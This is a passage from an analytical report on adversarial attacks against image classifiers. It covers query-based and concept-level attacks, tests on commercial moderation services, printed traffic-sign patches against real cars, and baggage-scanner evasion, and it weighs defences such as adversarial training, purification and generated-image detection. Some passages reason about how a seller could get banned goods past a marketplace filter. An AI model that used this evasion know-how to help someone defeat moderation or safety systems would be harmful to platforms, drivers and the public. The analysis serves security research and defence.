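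Eleven classifiers averaged 89.4% accuracy on the original photographs. Chen and colleagues' basic attack reduced this to 21.3% with up to 360 queries per image and to 12.1% with up to 720. The best transfer attack in their comparison reduced accuracy to 17.7% without querying the target classifier, so the query-based attack beat it only with the larger budget.

A stronger version also steers the diffusion model towards the wrong label that currently scores highest. This cut accuracy to 6.1%, but it could add features of the wrong class to the picture. The images also scored worse on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. Attackers who query the model therefore face a milder form of the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues describe for transfer.

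### Why the figures can't be ranked

| Attack | What it produces | What the attacker sees | Goal | Result | Check on the images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept-level attack, transfer from ResNet-50 (Zhang and colleagues) | A new picture of the same object | Nothing from the victim | One chosen label | At most 2.82% succeed | People |
| DiffAttack, transfer from ResNet-50 (Pan and colleagues) | An altered photograph | Nothing from the victim | Any wrong label | 60.9% wrong on average | Automatic measures |
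| Scenario attack (Song and colleagues) | A photograph with a new setting or surface | Scores, up to 100 queries | Any wrong label | 77.9% to 97.7% succeed | A language model |
| Score-guided diffusion (Chen and colleagues) | A photograph with altered details | Scores, up to 720 queries | Any wrong label | Accuracy falls to 12.1% | Automatic measures |

The 2.82% and 97.7% results differ in the goal, the images and the judge as well as in the use of queries, so the gap between them can't be attributed to queries alone. The untargeted transfer rates show that changing the goal alone can change a result by tens of percentage points.

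The judge matters most for the scenario attack. The same language model proposes the edits and decides whether they preserve the subject, and no people checked its decisions. Some edits also change the subject's material or colour. Under the colour rule in Zhang and colleagues' user study, annotators might have rejected some of these successes. A buyer who wants one particular knife might also reject them.

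Neither query attack varies an object's pose or viewpoint while keeping its identity fixed. The scenario attack mostly changes what surrounds the subject or covers its surface, and Chen and colleagues' images largely keep both the pose and the background. ViewFool comes closer, but it can't change the pose or the setting. Estimated gradients could in principle replace real ones in the concept-level attack, because both methods build on the same equation. Nobody has reported trying this, and it might take a great many queries, since the concept-level attack uses the gradient at every step of generating an image.

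However, a seller who already has a clear photograph of the knife may not need the full attack, because they can change only the setting. If the seller can see the target model's scores, this scenario attack is a more immediate concern for a marketplace than the full attack, even though it is less general.

### How many tries an attacker needs

A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If each image succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$, and the first success takes $1/p$ tries on average. At the best transfer rate from ResNet-50, $p=0.0282$, the first success takes about 35 tries on average, and 50 tries give a 76% chance of at least one. At the conservative selection's rate of 0.26%, 50 tries give a 12% chance. The scenario attack's transferred pictures have an untargeted success rate of roughly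 50%, so the first success takes about two tries on average.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. The 2.82% is an average over many objects and labels, and some combinations may be far easier than others. Suppose that only a certain share of subjects can ever fool the victim, and that the average stays at 2.82%:

| Share of subjects that can succeed | Success rate per image for those subjects | Chance of a success in 5 tries | Chance of a success in 50 tries |
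| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2.82% | 13% | 76% |
| Half | 5.64% | 13% | 47% |
| One in ten | 28.2% | 8% | 10% |
| 2.82% | 100% | 3% | 3% |

If the successes were mostly dogs mistaken for other breeds, the true figure would be near the bottom of the table, and a knife seller could upload many pictures without getting any past the classifier. Correlation also helps attackers, because a seller who gets one picture of an item through can expect similar pictures of it to get through too.

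Query attacks don't rely on blind repetition, but they do rely on what the victim reveals. Chen and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 by comparing their attack with an older method that sees only the final label, which they adapted to the same diffusion model:

| Queries per image | Accuracy left, attacker sees scores | Accuracy left, attacker sees only the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 360 | 20.8% | 37.9% |
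| 720 | 10.3% | 39.4% |
| 7,200 | not reported | 45.2% |

Hiding the scores made the attack much less effective, and extra queries didn't make up for it. The label-only method moves each picture back towards the original photograph until the picture is just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. Saving the pictures as ordinary image files rounded their pixel values, which was enough to return many of them to the correct label. But the classifier still misclassified more than half of the pictures, and a better label-only method might do more damage.

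The scenario attack also loses its guidance without scores, since all failed edits then look equally bad. Song and colleagues didn't test a label-only victim, but one of their comparisons suggests how well the attack might still work. They removed the feedback and the combining of edits, leaving a search that only needed to detect whether an edit succeeded. When they applied the edits it found to new photographs, classifiers got 27% to 31% wrong on average, compared with 42% to 44% for the full attack. Some of those errors would have happened without the edits, but an attacker who succeeds with even a fifth of edited pictures needs only five tries on average.

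A platform can make repeated attempts harder by closing accounts after a set number of rejected uploads. If the limit were five, a seller with a 2.82% success rate per independent image would need seven or eight accounts on average. An attack that used 720 queries, nearly all of them rejected, would need about 144 accounts. The scenario attack, which takes about 15 queries per success on ResNet-50, would need about three if the platform returned scores. Closing accounts at the first rejection would raise that to about 15, but honest users would also lose their accounts whenever the filter mistook something like a bread knife for a weapon.

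## Does it work against deployed systems, and what would an error cost?

Most of the success rates so far come from research classifiers that read an image file and return a label. A marketplace filter or a car has its own source of images and goes through several steps between assigning a label and acting on it. Nobody appears to have published a test of a concept-level attack on a commercial moderation service, a baggage scanner or a car. Researchers have tested simple edits, printed patches and unusual poses on commercial systems or realistic copies of them, and these tests are the best available guide to how well a concept-level attack would work.

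### Uploading a picture or arranging a scene

An attacker who uploads a picture controls every pixel the classifier receives, apart from any changes the platform makes by resizing or compressing the file. The attacker can generate the picture or photograph a real object from whatever angle works, and can test the result on a substitute model before uploading it.

Someone who faces another person's camera controls only part of the scene. Let $s$ be what the attacker arranges, such as a patch on a sign, and let $v$ be everything else that affects the picture, including the camera's position, its distance and the light. The camera takes the picture $R(s,v)$. If $y$ is the correct label, the attack succeeds with probability

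$$P_v\big[f(R(s,v)) \neq y\big],$$

and an arrangement that works for one $v$ may fail for the next. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, saw this happen in video. The network's output was close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the software. This matters little to a seller who can upload another picture, but a smuggler at an airport may not get a second try.

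An attacker can use a generated picture directly only against a system that accepts uploaded images. A picture of a stop sign from an odd angle may fool a classifier, but it doesn't change the real sign. To use the picture against a camera, an attacker has to print it or use it as a guide for posing a real object, as Ruan and colleagues did when they filmed twelve objects.

Newer generators may change this. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate 3D objects from a text description and optimise them over many camera positions, so that each object causes errors from more than one view. An attacker would still have to manufacture the object. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) generate whole street scenes as they would be recorded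 by a car's LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. These scenes exist only as data, so an attacker would have to break into the car's data stream or build a street that returns the same readings.

| Use | Route | Who gains from an error | What must stay recognisable, and to whom | Does a generated picture help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited goods online | Upload | The seller | The item, to buyers | Yes |
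| Abusive images | Upload | The person posting | The victim or message, to viewers | Yes |
| Remote identity checks | Upload or live camera | An impostor | The victim's face, to the system | Yes, as a forgery |
| Baggage X-rays | Scene | A smuggler | Nothing | No |
| Road signs | Scene | A saboteur | The sign, to drivers | Only in print |
| Medical scans | File, with inside access | A fraudster or saboteur | The patient's anatomy, to doctors | Rarely |
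| Military recognition from the air | Scene | The opposing force | Nothing | Only as a guide to poses |

### Moderation of goods and abusive images

The largest recent test of commercial moderation used no optimisation at all. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, sent about 600,000 queries to three widely used services. They tried seven simple edits, such as blurring a picture or removing its colour, and counted only pictures that the service had flagged before the edit:

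$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{pictures flagged before the edit and passed after it}}{\text{pictures flagged before the edit}}.$$

This separates the effect of the edit from the service's ordinary mistakes. The services mostly coped with the three edits that have no adjustable strength. On a sample of pornographic images, eight of the nine combinations of service and edit let through between 0.8% and 9% of the flagged pictures, but the ninth let through 44%. Edits of adjustable strength could do more damage. In one case, nearly half of the flagged pictures got through even though a standard measure of similarity to the original stayed above a set minimum. In a broader test of one service, self-harm images and pictures containing text were especially vulnerable.

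These tests don't cover the marketplace seller, because the pictures showed sexual, violent, self-harm and hateful content rather than knives or protected animals. For the adjustable edits, the tests also used a similarity score instead of human judgement to assess whether the content was still recognisable. These edits change the surface of one picture, while a concept-level attack changes the scene, so a service that resists one could still fail on the other.

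Moderation systems miss some harmful images even without an attack. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports how well these systems recognise AI-generated images that people have judged harmful. One commercial service flagged only 30.4% of the sexually explicit images, though nearly everything it flagged was explicit. Two commercial services caught 4.3% and 6.8% of the hateful images.

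*Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tested six classifiers, four of them commercial, on 1,571 AI-generated optical illusions that contain a hateful message. Most of the classifiers detected very few. These illusions resemble concept-level images in that a generator makes a new picture around content that people can still recognise, but nobody had optimised them against a classifier.

The figures for hate partly reflect what the services cover. Alecci and colleagues note that one provider documents hate as a text-only category, and that another's five image categories don't include it. An attacker doesn't need to fool a service that doesn't check images for hate. The result for explicit pictures is harder to dismiss, although the annotators and the provider may define "explicit" differently. If a platform's filter misses seven in ten such pictures, a concept-level attack can add little.

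The AdvDreamer experiment is the closest thing to a concept-level test on a commercial model. Ruan and colleagues made GPT-4o less accurate by changing objects' poses. They found the poses by searching on a separate open model, and the poses transferred to GPT-4o, whose internals they couldn't inspect. One of the three moderation services runs on GPT-4o, according to the service's developer. However, random poses caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the task was answering questions about everyday objects.

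Moderation is closer to a yes-or-no question about what a picture shows. Ruan and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, a small open vision-language model, such questions about their filmed objects. It was right every time when the objects were in natural poses, but 45.1% of the time in the poses the search had found. On a separate set of 215 pictures that Ruan and colleagues chose for their difficulty, most of 13 vision-language models scored below 50%. Because of that selection, and because the models date from 2024 or earlier, the scores are weak evidence of how often a current moderation service would fail.

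### Faces and identity documents

An impostor can try to pass a remote identity check by showing a forgery of the victim's face, as the tax fraudsters did, which the face matcher correctly identifies as the victim's. The impostor can also show their own face, altered so that people still see the impostor but the matcher identifies the victim. Only the second method is an adversarial attack in the sense used here.

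The second way is useful mainly where a guard is watching, because the guard has to see an ordinary face that matches the person present. In a remote check with no human observer, it is simpler to use a good forgery of the victim, which image generators already help produce. Someone trying to evade a watchlist has an easier task than an impostor, because any failure to match is enough, but they usually face someone else's camera and can't upload a chosen picture.

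A concept-level attack can also change very little in an image meant for an identity check, and a document has to match an official layout as well. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their attack on pictures of faces, so their success rates can't be applied to identity checks.

### Baggage X-rays

A smuggler wants both the baggage-scanning software and the person at the screen to miss an item, whereas people can still recognise the object in a typical adversarial example. A generated photograph of a knife is useless to the smuggler because the scanner takes its own image of the bag. The smuggler can change how the item lies in the bag and what surrounds it, but not the angle of the scan.

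For *X-Adv* (2023), researchers printed small metal objects with optimised shapes, packed them in boxes with blades and scissors, and ran the boxes through a real scanner of a type common at stations and airports. The manufacturer keeps its detection software secret, so they used three research detectors. The table gives results for two of these detectors as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the items and raises fewer false alarms.

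| Where the printed objects lay | Score, DOAM detector | Score, Faster R-CNN detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No printed objects | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Positions chosen by a search | 33.2 | 24.7 |
| The same positions, slightly shifted or turned | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| Random positions | 76.2 | 75.6 |

Most of the effect disappears when the objects are arranged at random. For a bag that somebody carries, drops on a belt and pushes into a machine, the effect is probably between the values in the last two rows.

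The scores also overstate what a smuggler would gain. Both missed items and false alarms lower the scores, but a false alarm makes a search of the bag more likely. The test set had only 80 images of 16 printed objects, and nobody knows how the manufacturer's software would have performed.

Ordinary packing already makes screening difficult. *DERA* (2026), which proposes a new detector, describes overlapping objects and clutter as defining features of real screening images and reports that small items are much more likely to go undetected. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 46,642 scans that systematically varies the position, angle and concealment of 20 kinds of dangerous item. It shows two scans in which GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to mention a blade and a 3D-printed gun. A third model, LLaVA-NeXT, misidentified the baggage scans as medical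 scans. Two examples can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that general-purpose models of that generation were trained on too few X-rays to screen bags.

### Printed patches and commercial cars

Researchers have tested road-sign attacks on real products more thoroughly. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. A larger study later examined whether such results hold for cars in general.

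Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from leading US brands, model years 2023 or 2024, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They took three published attacks that use printed patches to hide a sign from the software, and made a version of each attack against each of two research models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack and target. The researchers tested each combination by driving past a sign three times in an empty rooftop car park, and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

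Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two worked all three times, both against the stop sign function of the same car. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between research models. The gap probably isn't due to poor reproduction of the attacks, since the rebuilt versions roughly matched or beat the originals when the researchers repeated the original tests. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper but fooled none of these four, so an attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on another.

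The test conditions may have made the sign easier for the cars to recognise. The cars drove at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit, and started about 50 metres away, so they had roughly 22 seconds to recognise it. At 30 mph, they would cover the same distance in less than four seconds. The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four.

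### Why a missed frame isn't a missed sign

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for a single second, which is one possible reason for the failures. When the researchers then hid the sign for up to a minute, these cars still responded to it on reaching the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas an attack that makes a non-existent sign appear needs to work only once.

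Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and suppose the attack works in each with probability $x$. If the stretches are independent,

$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With five stretches, which Wang and colleagues consider realistic, the two probabilities are far apart:

| Success rate in each stretch | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
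| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 59.0% | over 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of this formula, which allows for different speeds and distances, to measurements of printed stop signs. With white-box access, the three hiding attacks fooled the research models in 47.5% to 87.1% of frames, but the estimated chance of hiding the sign throughout was only 5.2% to 45.1%. On other models, the average fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6%. One of the original papers also included an attack that makes signs appear, which had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on other models.

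Assuming independence exaggerates the contrast, because a patch that works in one stretch will often work in the next, where the light and angle are similar. If the patch either worked in every stretch or failed in every stretch, both probabilities would equal $x$. Real cars should fall somewhere between full independence and this case.

Differences between the recognition models must also help explain why attacks failed in the car park, since memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that didn't store signs in memory still recognised the stop sign in all six attacks, while the car that two of the attacks fooled did store them.

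An attack that makes a sign appear is also the road attack most like Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which a picture of one thing receives a chosen wrong label. The car would detect a sign where people saw a poster of something harmless. But a second classifier rarely gave the concept-level images the chosen label, even as digital files. A printed version, which nobody appears to have tried, would also have to work at different distances and in different light, and the car would have to find a sign in a whole street scene.

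### From a missed sign to a crash

A car that fails to recognise a stop sign in some frames may still stop in time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in a simulator in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They filmed printed stop signs from the roadside and measured how often research models detected them at each distance. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with software that tracks objects, plans a path and controls the brakes. The attacks fooled the models in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, depending on the attack and model, but the simulated car stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

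The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack fooled its model about half the time overall, but the model still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. The tracking software combined these detections, so the car had registered the sign before it had to brake.

An attacker can allow for this. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size, the rate of stop sign violations rose by around 70%. The first result shows that earlier attacks had the wrong goal, but it does not prove that tracking makes a car safe. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the failure of those earlier attacks as a reason to test complete driving systems on real hardware. It also cites patches on the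 road surface that made automated steering take the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

Other parts of a car can correct a wrong label, but each covers only certain errors. A map that records a stop sign can prompt the car to stop when the camera misses it, unless the sign is new or temporary. LiDAR can detect something person-sized in the road even if the camera mislabels a pedestrian, but it can't read a sign. A human driver can correct either error if they are watching the road.

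Checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If two independent checks each catch 90% of errors, one error in 100 gets past both. If both checks rely on the same camera and always fail together, one error in ten gets past them. Extra components can also introduce weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues found that many vulnerabilities in the systems they examined came from the code that combined several models' outputs. In one type of failure, the first model didn't reject an invalid input, so the next model processed data it wasn't designed for.

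Some newer driving systems use a single network to go from sensor data to a planned path, which leaves fewer separate steps where an error could be caught. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches against such planners on a driving benchmark. On one driving log, the collision rates of two planners doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%. For one of them, the share of cases that left too little time to avoid a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the car leave the road. These are research planners that already collided often on that log without an attack, so the doubling is better evidence that patches increase collisions than of how large the increase would be on real roads.

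A physical attack can also depend on viewpoint. *PHANTOM* (2025) introduces one based on anamorphic art, which looks right only from a particular position. A moving car passes through that position quickly, so the car's memory of earlier detections matters here too. A brief false detection could be enough to make the car register something that isn't there, but a brief missed detection wouldn't hide a sign the car has already detected.

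### Medical scans and military recognition

An attacker who wants a medical classifier to err has to change the patient, the scanner or the file. The file is the easiest to change, but a hospital insider who can alter it can often edit the medical record instead. A fraudulent clinic is a more plausible attacker, because it produces the scans itself and may submit them to an insurer's software. If a doctor also reviewed the claim, the altered scan would have to convince the doctor too.

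An attacker can change little at the concept level in a medical scan. Standard procedures fix the patient's position and the angle of the scan, and there is no background to replace. The generator would have to preserve the disease, which may occupy only a small part of the image, and enough anatomical detail to match the patient's earlier scans. If the image kept the patient recognisable but removed the tumour, it would be a forgery, and a classifier that found no tumour in it would be correct.

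A force that wants to hide vehicles from an aerial camera has no reason to keep them recognisable to people, because it wants to fool the human analyst too. Nets, decoys and tree cover can do that without any knowledge of the classifier. If the force can't insert a generated picture into the other side's image feed, it could at most use the picture as a hint about which positions and surroundings make a classifier fail. The vehicle's crew would then have to reproduce them without knowing the camera's exact angle. The opposite error, labelling a civilian vehicle as military, may be worse because the people inside can die. Whether they do depends largely on how carefully a person checks the label before anyone acts on it.

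### The cost of one error

A missed listing and a wrong braking decision differ in how often attackers can cause them, how likely somebody is to catch them, and how much harm they do. Let $q$ be the probability that an attempt produces the wrong label, $r$ the probability that no later step corrects it, and $C$ the harm from an uncorrected error. The expected harm per attempt is $qrC$.

For an uploaded listing, $q$ may be high, and $r$ is close to 1 if the filter makes the final decision. The harm is often limited because the platform can take the listing down when somebody reports it, though it can't recover a gun the seller has already shipped. Removal helps less with an abusive picture, since viewers may have copied it within minutes.

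On the road, $q$ is low in tests of commercial cars and other parts of the system reduce $r$, but $C$ can be a death. One patch can also affect many cars without further effort by the attacker. As an invented example, suppose that a patch hides a stop sign from one car model, which makes up 2% of the 1,000 cars that pass each day. Then 20 cars a day fail to detect the sign. If drivers correct all but one in 1,000 of these errors, one car runs the stop sign every 50 days. If drivers rely on the software and correct only nine in ten, two cars run it every day. This drop in attention increases the number of cars that run the sign a hundredfold, while a patch that fooled twice as many cars would only double it.

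A driver who sees that the car is ignoring a stop sign may have a few seconds to brake. If the car instead brakes for a sign that isn't there, its driver has less time to intervene, and the driver behind has to react as well. The cars' memory for signs makes this false braking easier to cause, although it protects against missed signs. A manufacturer that tested only whether attackers could hide signs would not find this problem.

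A single item missed at an airport can also kill people, and $C$ may be larger there than in most road accidents. The value of $r$ depends on whether a person looks at every scan or only at those the software flags. If the software clears bags by itself, the items it misses go straight through, so even a small $q$ matters. Letting software clear listings by itself at a marketplace would also let more banned listings through, but customers and moderators could still report them afterwards.

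## Can defenders stop it?

An operator whose software makes the final decision can train the classifier to resist attacks, clean each picture before classifying it, or add checks of a different kind. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on concept-level images, detecting generated pictures and combining several methods, but they tested none of these defences against their own attack. The best available evidence comes from defences against related attacks. It is fairly encouraging for defending against changes of viewpoint, but much less so for detecting generated pictures.

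### Training on adversarial images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $W$ until its loss on a set of labelled pictures is low. Adversarial training first replaces each picture with the most damaging altered version that a search can find:

$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(f_W(x'),y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a training picture, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $S(x)$ the set of altered versions that the search may use. Researchers call this a minimax problem because it has a maximisation inside a minimisation. Changing the parameters may change the worst version of a picture, so the search has to keep running throughout training, which takes a lot of computation.

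Adversarial training prepares the network only for pictures in $S(x)$, the set of altered versions of the picture $x$ that the training allows. This set is usually norm-bounded, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. Moving a corgi from a lawn to a kitchen floor changes many pixel values by ten times as much, so the training doesn't cover that change.

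A network can also do well under this training while still relying on misleading cues. If it has learned to associate grass with dogs, the training won't correct this, because a change of 0.03 per value cannot remove a lawn. The training penalises reliance only on patterns faint enough for such a change to erase. This would explain why adversarial training barely reduced the success of the concept-level attack. Ruan and colleagues likewise found that networks trained against pixel changes did poorly on ImageNet-V+, their test set of misleading viewpoints.

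The remedy is to put changes of scene into $S(x)$. Ruan and colleagues did this for viewpoint with Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training (VIAT), which solves

$$\min_W \sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{p_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\big[L(f_W(R_i(v)),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big).$$

The inner part runs ViewFool's search for bad camera positions $v$ on each of $N$ objects, where $R_i(v)$ is the picture of object $i$ from position $v$. The entropy term $H(p_i)$ also stops the network from memorising a few bad viewpoints, by keeping their range wide.

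ViewFool was too slow for this purpose. Its successor, GMVFool, is about 160 times faster, according to Ruan and colleagues' extended study. After a full search at the start, the team updated the search for only one object per class in each round of training. Objects in the same class tend to have similar bad viewpoints, so half the time the team also used one object's viewpoints on another object in its class.

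They trained on computer-made objects from 100 classes, nine objects per class, and kept a tenth for testing. The training mixed one picture from a bad viewpoint with every 32 ordinary photographs. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Training pictures | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, searched viewpoints | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, searched viewpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
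| Ordinary photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| With common views of the objects added | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| With random views added | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| With searched views added (VIAT) | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Searching for bad views improves on random views by 26 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16. It barely reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is unusual. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) shows the more familiar trade-off in ImageNet classifiers built on a diffusion model to resist small pixel changes. One version was right on 74.3% of ordinary pictures and 39.0% of attacked ones, while another was right on 61.9% of ordinary pictures and 46.3% of attacked ones. VIAT may avoid this trade-off because a bus seen from above is still a valid picture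 of a bus, and because only about 3% of its training pictures showed such views.

### How far the training carries over

VIAT's gains on real photographs were much smaller. ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from odd angles and in unusual places. On video frames of real objects, accuracy rose from 81.42% to 86.93% for cameras but only from 38.82% to 39.75% for chairs. This may be partly because the network was trained on computer-made objects. Real photographs also contain difficulties that moving a camera around a rigid object doesn't address, such as a dog curled up asleep or a knife on a patterned tablecloth.

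The 83.13% in the table is better evidence for VIAT than its result on ImageNet-V+, because it comes from objects kept out of training. ViT-B/16 scored 75.49% on ImageNet-V+ after VIAT training, far above the previous best of 29.37%, but that dataset appears to show the same 1,000 objects that supplied the training views, so most of them were probably familiar to the network. A marketplace needs protection that extends to new objects, since its classifier will rarely have been trained on the particular knife on sale. According to Ruan and colleagues, Alcorn and colleagues' earlier training on computer-drawn poses helped only with objects used in that training.

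A classifier's measured accuracy also depends on which attack is used to test it. When Yagoda and colleagues tested their classifiers on small pictures of ten kinds of object, one version was right 60.64% of the time under a common attack but only 4% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. VIAT has been tested against only two closely related searches, and a better one might find more failures. Even at 83% accuracy, about one in six of the views found by a search would still fool the classifier, so an attacker would need around six independent tries on average.

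A mathematical guarantee would avoid this problem. Ruan and colleagues' extended study introduces one, ViewRS, which uses randomised smoothing. It classifies an object from many randomly shifted viewpoints and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, the defender can calculate a distance within which no camera movement will change it. This is useful for testing a classifier on objects that the defender can view from all sides. A platform that receives a single photograph doesn't have the other views, and the guarantee doesn't cover a new background.

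Zhang and colleagues' proposal goes further than VIAT, because training on concept-level images would cover pose, viewpoint and background together. They warn that it may reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. At their rate of 8 hours and 20 minutes per object, preparing generators for 1,000 objects would take one data-centre chip about 347 days, or 100 chips three and a half days. A large company could afford this, and would have to do it only once, since the concept distribution doesn't depend on the classifier. But it would have to keep making new adversarial pictures during training, because those depend on the classifier, which changes as it trains. Nobody has shown that the result would resist a fresh concept-level attack, or that it would protect objects outside the training set.

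### Cleaning the picture first

Purification changes the classifier's input and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. The defender uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures to make each incoming picture more like them. One method, DiffPure, adds enough noise to overwhelm a faint adversarial pattern, then removes the noise step by step. Another adjusts the incoming picture to increase $\log p(x)$, the logarithm of its probability under the model.

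Raising a picture's probability works as a defence if the attacker has added something that ordinary pictures don't contain. But the concept-level attack draws its pictures from a distribution that favours realistic views of the object. If the attack moves a corgi from a lawn to a kitchen floor, the new picture is already ordinary, and there is no reason to expect that raising its probability would put the dog back on the lawn.

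Purification might still weaken the attack. In the earlier toy example, the attacker relied mostly on $q_1$, the patterns that only one classifier mistakes for a panda. If these patterns are faint, the noise added during purification could erase them and leave only the unusual scene. Running the published images through a purifier would show how much of the attack's success comes from the patterns and how much from the scene, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

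Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, extended purification to changes that do more than add a faint pattern, such as blur. Their method tries to recover both the original picture $x$ and the parameters $\varepsilon$ of whatever changed it:

$$\max_{x,\varepsilon}\;\log p(x)+\log p(\varepsilon)+\log p(x_{\text{adv}}\mid x,\varepsilon).$$

For a blurred picture $x_{\text{adv}}$, $\varepsilon$ describes the blur. The first term favours a realistic original, and the second favours a modest amount of blur. The third requires that applying the proposed blur to the proposed original reproduces $x_{\text{adv}}$. Without the third term, the purifier could turn the picture into a realistic image of something else.

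Nan and colleagues tested this on 512 pictures of traffic signs, under attacks designed separately for each defence. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still got right:

| Defence | Blur | Patch covering part of the sign | Distortion | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 33.8% |
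| Ordinary purification (DiffPure) | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 43.2% |
| NAPPure, type of change unknown | 76.2% | 57.2% | 37.4% | 56.9% |
| NAPPure, type of change known | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 70.8% |

The best version requires the defender to know in advance whether the attack uses blur, a patch or distortion. The other version tries to correct for all three together with ordinary added patterns, and still does better than DiffPure. Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly for traffic signs, from 95.1% to about 94%. It fell more for pictures of general objects, from 96.7% to 84.4% with the version that corrects distortion.

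The test pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, and NAPPure took 500 rounds of adjustment to clean each one, which could be slow for a platform that handles millions of large photographs. A more basic obstacle is that NAPPure needs a formula, or a trained substitute for one, that turns the clean picture into the attacked one. A blurred picture has an obvious clean original, but when an attack changes a corgi's pose or background, it's unclear which picture NAPPure should recover, because no single pose or background is correct.

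A version could treat the camera's position as the unknown $\varepsilon$ and turn every object to a standard view. It would have to fill in whatever the photograph doesn't show, and its mistakes could help the attacker. For instance, a model trained on many kitchen tools and few weapons might reconstruct a half-hidden dagger as a spatula.

### Looking for signs of a generator

A generated-image detector looks for traces of the process that made an image, such as regular patterns in the fine detail, rather than at what the image shows. Zhang and colleagues call such techniques an effective countermeasure because their attack's images come straight from a generative model. They also say the attack is very hard to detect, which is consistent only if they mean by human viewers. In the nearest measurement, GPT-4o missed most images from the single-image version of the attack, which is discouraging.

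Detectors can do well on images straight from a generator. *SSAFE* (2026) reports one that recognised 94.2% of images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and wrongly flagged 1.7% of real photographs. Its performance depended heavily on the training images. When trained on a different, larger set, the detector caught every GPT-Image-1 image but also flagged about 70% of the real photographs, which would make it useless.

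AI-generated pictures that have circulated online are harder to detect. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 generated or AI-edited images from news sites, fact-checkers and social media, and on 638 real photographs of similar subjects. The ten purely visual detectors caught 27.62% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 11.60% of the photographs. All ten did worse than on older test sets. General-purpose models that handle both pictures and text did better. The best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.57% of the photographs.

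These models' advantage may not help a marketplace much, because they sometimes relied on knowledge of the news. One rejected a picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly because it knew that the sign had survived the fire. A model can't check a photograph of a knife on a table in this way. On the other hand, the collection includes small edits to real photographs, which are especially hard to catch. A wholly generated concept-level image may be easier to detect, particularly since Zhang and colleagues used an old generator. But the attacker can alter the image afterwards, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *WildFakeToolBench* that ordinary image processing can make six leading detectors miss generated images.

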